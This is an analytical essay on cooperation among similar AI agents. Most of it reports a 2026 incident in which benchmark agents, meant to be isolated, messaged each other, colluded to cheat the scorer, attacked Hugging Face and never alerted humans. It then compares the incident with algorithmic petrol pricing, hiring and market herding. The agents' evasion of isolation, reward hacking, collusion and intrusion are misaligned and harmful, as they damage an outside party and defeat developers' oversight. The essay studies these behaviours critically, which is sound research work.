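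In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had launched separately began to work together without permission. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program using one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but some found a way to leave messages for each other. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

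About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal research model and around 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, says the attack grew out of a larger effort to cheat on the benchmark. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the specified flaw is no use in 30–40% of its tasks, and many of the agents on the board had such a task. They wanted a general way to get a passing score and hoped to find information about the automated scorer in Hugging Face's systems.

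The agents divided up the work. One of them sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents received tasks that traced back to it. The agents also set up personal mailboxes and rules for pausing or vetoing a risky step. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys so that others could check who had signed a message, though one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A signature is much harder to fake than a name, but it only identifies the sender and does not show that the sender will cooperate.

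Some agents helped the others by running experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing and would be useful only to agents still working. Some of them volunteered, and others gave in after repeated requests. METR did not notice any agents free riding, for example by working only on their own task while urging others to do the generally useful work.

### Common task, communication or shared origin

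A shared task explains much of the cooperation. METR's investigators used an AI model to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack during its busiest hour. Agents could give more than one reason; 97 cited getting access to the scorer or information about it, and 21 cited helping peers, strengthening the group or reciprocity. A reader of an essay about the incident on the blog Planned Obsolescence similarly suggested that the agents were trying hard to finish their task and that communication was useful for that.

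But the agents still faced the dilemma despite their common goal. A way to fool the scorer would help every agent, including those that had contributed nothing, so a selfish agent would leave the risky experiments to others. The common goal therefore doesn't fully explain the sacrifices, but a little concern for other agents may be enough to complete the explanation. Many of the volunteers believed that they had already spoiled their own chance of passing. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance left and, by giving it up, can raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. On average, the others gain three passes in total and the agent loses 0.05 of a pass. The sacrifice is worthwhile to the agent if it values another agent's success at least a sixtieth as much as its own.

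The agents' behaviour partly fits this arithmetic. The agent that invented one type of experiment abandoned its own attempt after deciding the risk to its task was too high. But another agent, which still had a very large budget left, agreed to end its run for the group after others pressed it to. It reasoned that its own prospects might already be close to nothing.

Communication also mattered, because without the board the agents could not have assigned work, pooled their findings or put pressure on each other. Every newcomer could also see on the board what the others were doing. Over 90% of the agents that had been using it for at least four hours before the attack joined in. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, and no agent tried to alert a human. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This looks like the copying of group norms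 that Chen found in arbitrary groups.

The role of shared origin is the hardest to judge. Agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own, and METR suggests this may be because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Two agents seem to have invented mailboxes independently. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so identical weights were not necessary. Many agents named themselves after their tasks, so their names did not divide them by model family, unlike the labels in Del Giudice and colleagues' games.

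There is little sign that dependence between choices motivated the sacrifices. In the reasoning METR quotes, the volunteers cite altruism, fairness and the needs of the team, and none argues that other copies would volunteer if it did. An agent about to shut down would have gained nothing from other copies volunteering anyway.

One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, but METR did not have the scope to investigate this. If this is right, the agents' shared origin contributed by giving them a common habit of helping each other. They could have had that habit without considering how alike they were.

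METR's account of the agents' motives is also less certain than its count of their messages. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. The model often adopted the agents' point of view, and METR could not rule out that it had been deceptive. The investigators did not check in detail how the 100 agents' reasons were classified.

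### Petrol prices

The agents' cooperation harmed Hugging Face, just as cooperation between competing sellers harms their customers. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two petrol stations, cooperating means keeping the price high and defecting means undercutting the other station. If both raise their price by one cent a litre and each still sells 10,000 litres a day, their customers pay €200 more a day in total.

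Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, which gained wide access to pricing software in 2017. The researchers had no record of when each station adopted the software, so they inferred the date from sudden changes in how each station set prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) reported in an earlier draft that adoption raised profit margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted the software.

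This pattern is hard to explain if the software merely helped each station predict demand or control its costs, because stations with no competitors, and those whose only rival had not adopted the software, should then have gained too. Clark and Ershov (2023), who both worked on the study, conclude in an article with the same title that the software may have softened competition.

The pricing software could have raised margins in several ways. The programs might have learned that undercutting a rival brings a quick response, so high prices would rest on expected reciprocity. Rival stations might have used the same supplier, whose software coordinated their prices. Clark and Ershov compare this to a wheel, with the supplier as the hub and the stations as the spokes. Or similar programs might have reacted to the same market conditions in similar ways. Only this last explanation resembles dependence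 between players who decide alike, and higher margins alone don't distinguish it from the others.

The margins may also have risen for reasons other than the software, for example if stations adopted it where margins were about to rise anyway. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, since a decision for the whole brand should depend less on conditions at any one station. This would not help if brands adopted the software because they expected margins to rise across the country. The method of dating adoption could also count a station as an adopter when it had changed its pricing for some other reason.

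### Harm without cooperation

Similar systems can harm outsiders even if none of them is trying to cooperate. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants randomly and independently, 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

Some of that difference is legitimate, because firms that judge well should reject many of the same unsuitable people. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument that applicants can benefit on average when firms use the same model, because those who receive offers have more to choose from. But any mistake the models share harms the applicants whom every firm rejects.

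Employers can lose too. In an example from Ballestero and colleagues, half of all applicants are highly productive, and two firms use AI agents to screen them. Each agent can focus on CVs or on reference letters, which are equally informative. If the agents focus on different documents, 73% of each firm's recruits are highly productive. If they focus on the same ones, the share falls to 69% because both firms make the same mistakes. Language models, however, have difficulty choosing differently from one another.

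Financial regulators worry about the same weakness. The European Systemic Risk Board's scientific advisers have warned about uniform models. Ballestero and colleagues quote a similar 2023 warning by Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that AI could encourage herding if traders all rely on the same base model or data supplier. If similar agents all sell at once, the price falls further, so each of them receives less and everyone else who holds the asset loses too. Dependence between the agents' choices hurts them in this case, whereas in a Prisoner's Dilemma it can help both players.

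### Comparison groups

Unlike most prompted games, these cases had real consequences. Hugging Face had to deal with an intrusion, and German drivers paid the stations' prices. But nobody assigned agents to the message board or software to the petrol stations at random. Assad and colleagues could at least compare stations that adopted the software with stations that didn't, and markets where one station adopted it with markets where both did.

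METR had no such comparison. Nearly all the agents it studied had the same developer, similar tasks and access to the board, so any of the three could account for what they did. To separate these explanations, researchers could rerun the tasks in a sealed environment and change one condition at a time. They could give the agents unrelated tasks, replace half the agents with another company's model, or let them exchange findings without seeing who else had joined a project. For now they would have to use other models, because after the incident OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model that most of the agents ran on, and closed it to research.
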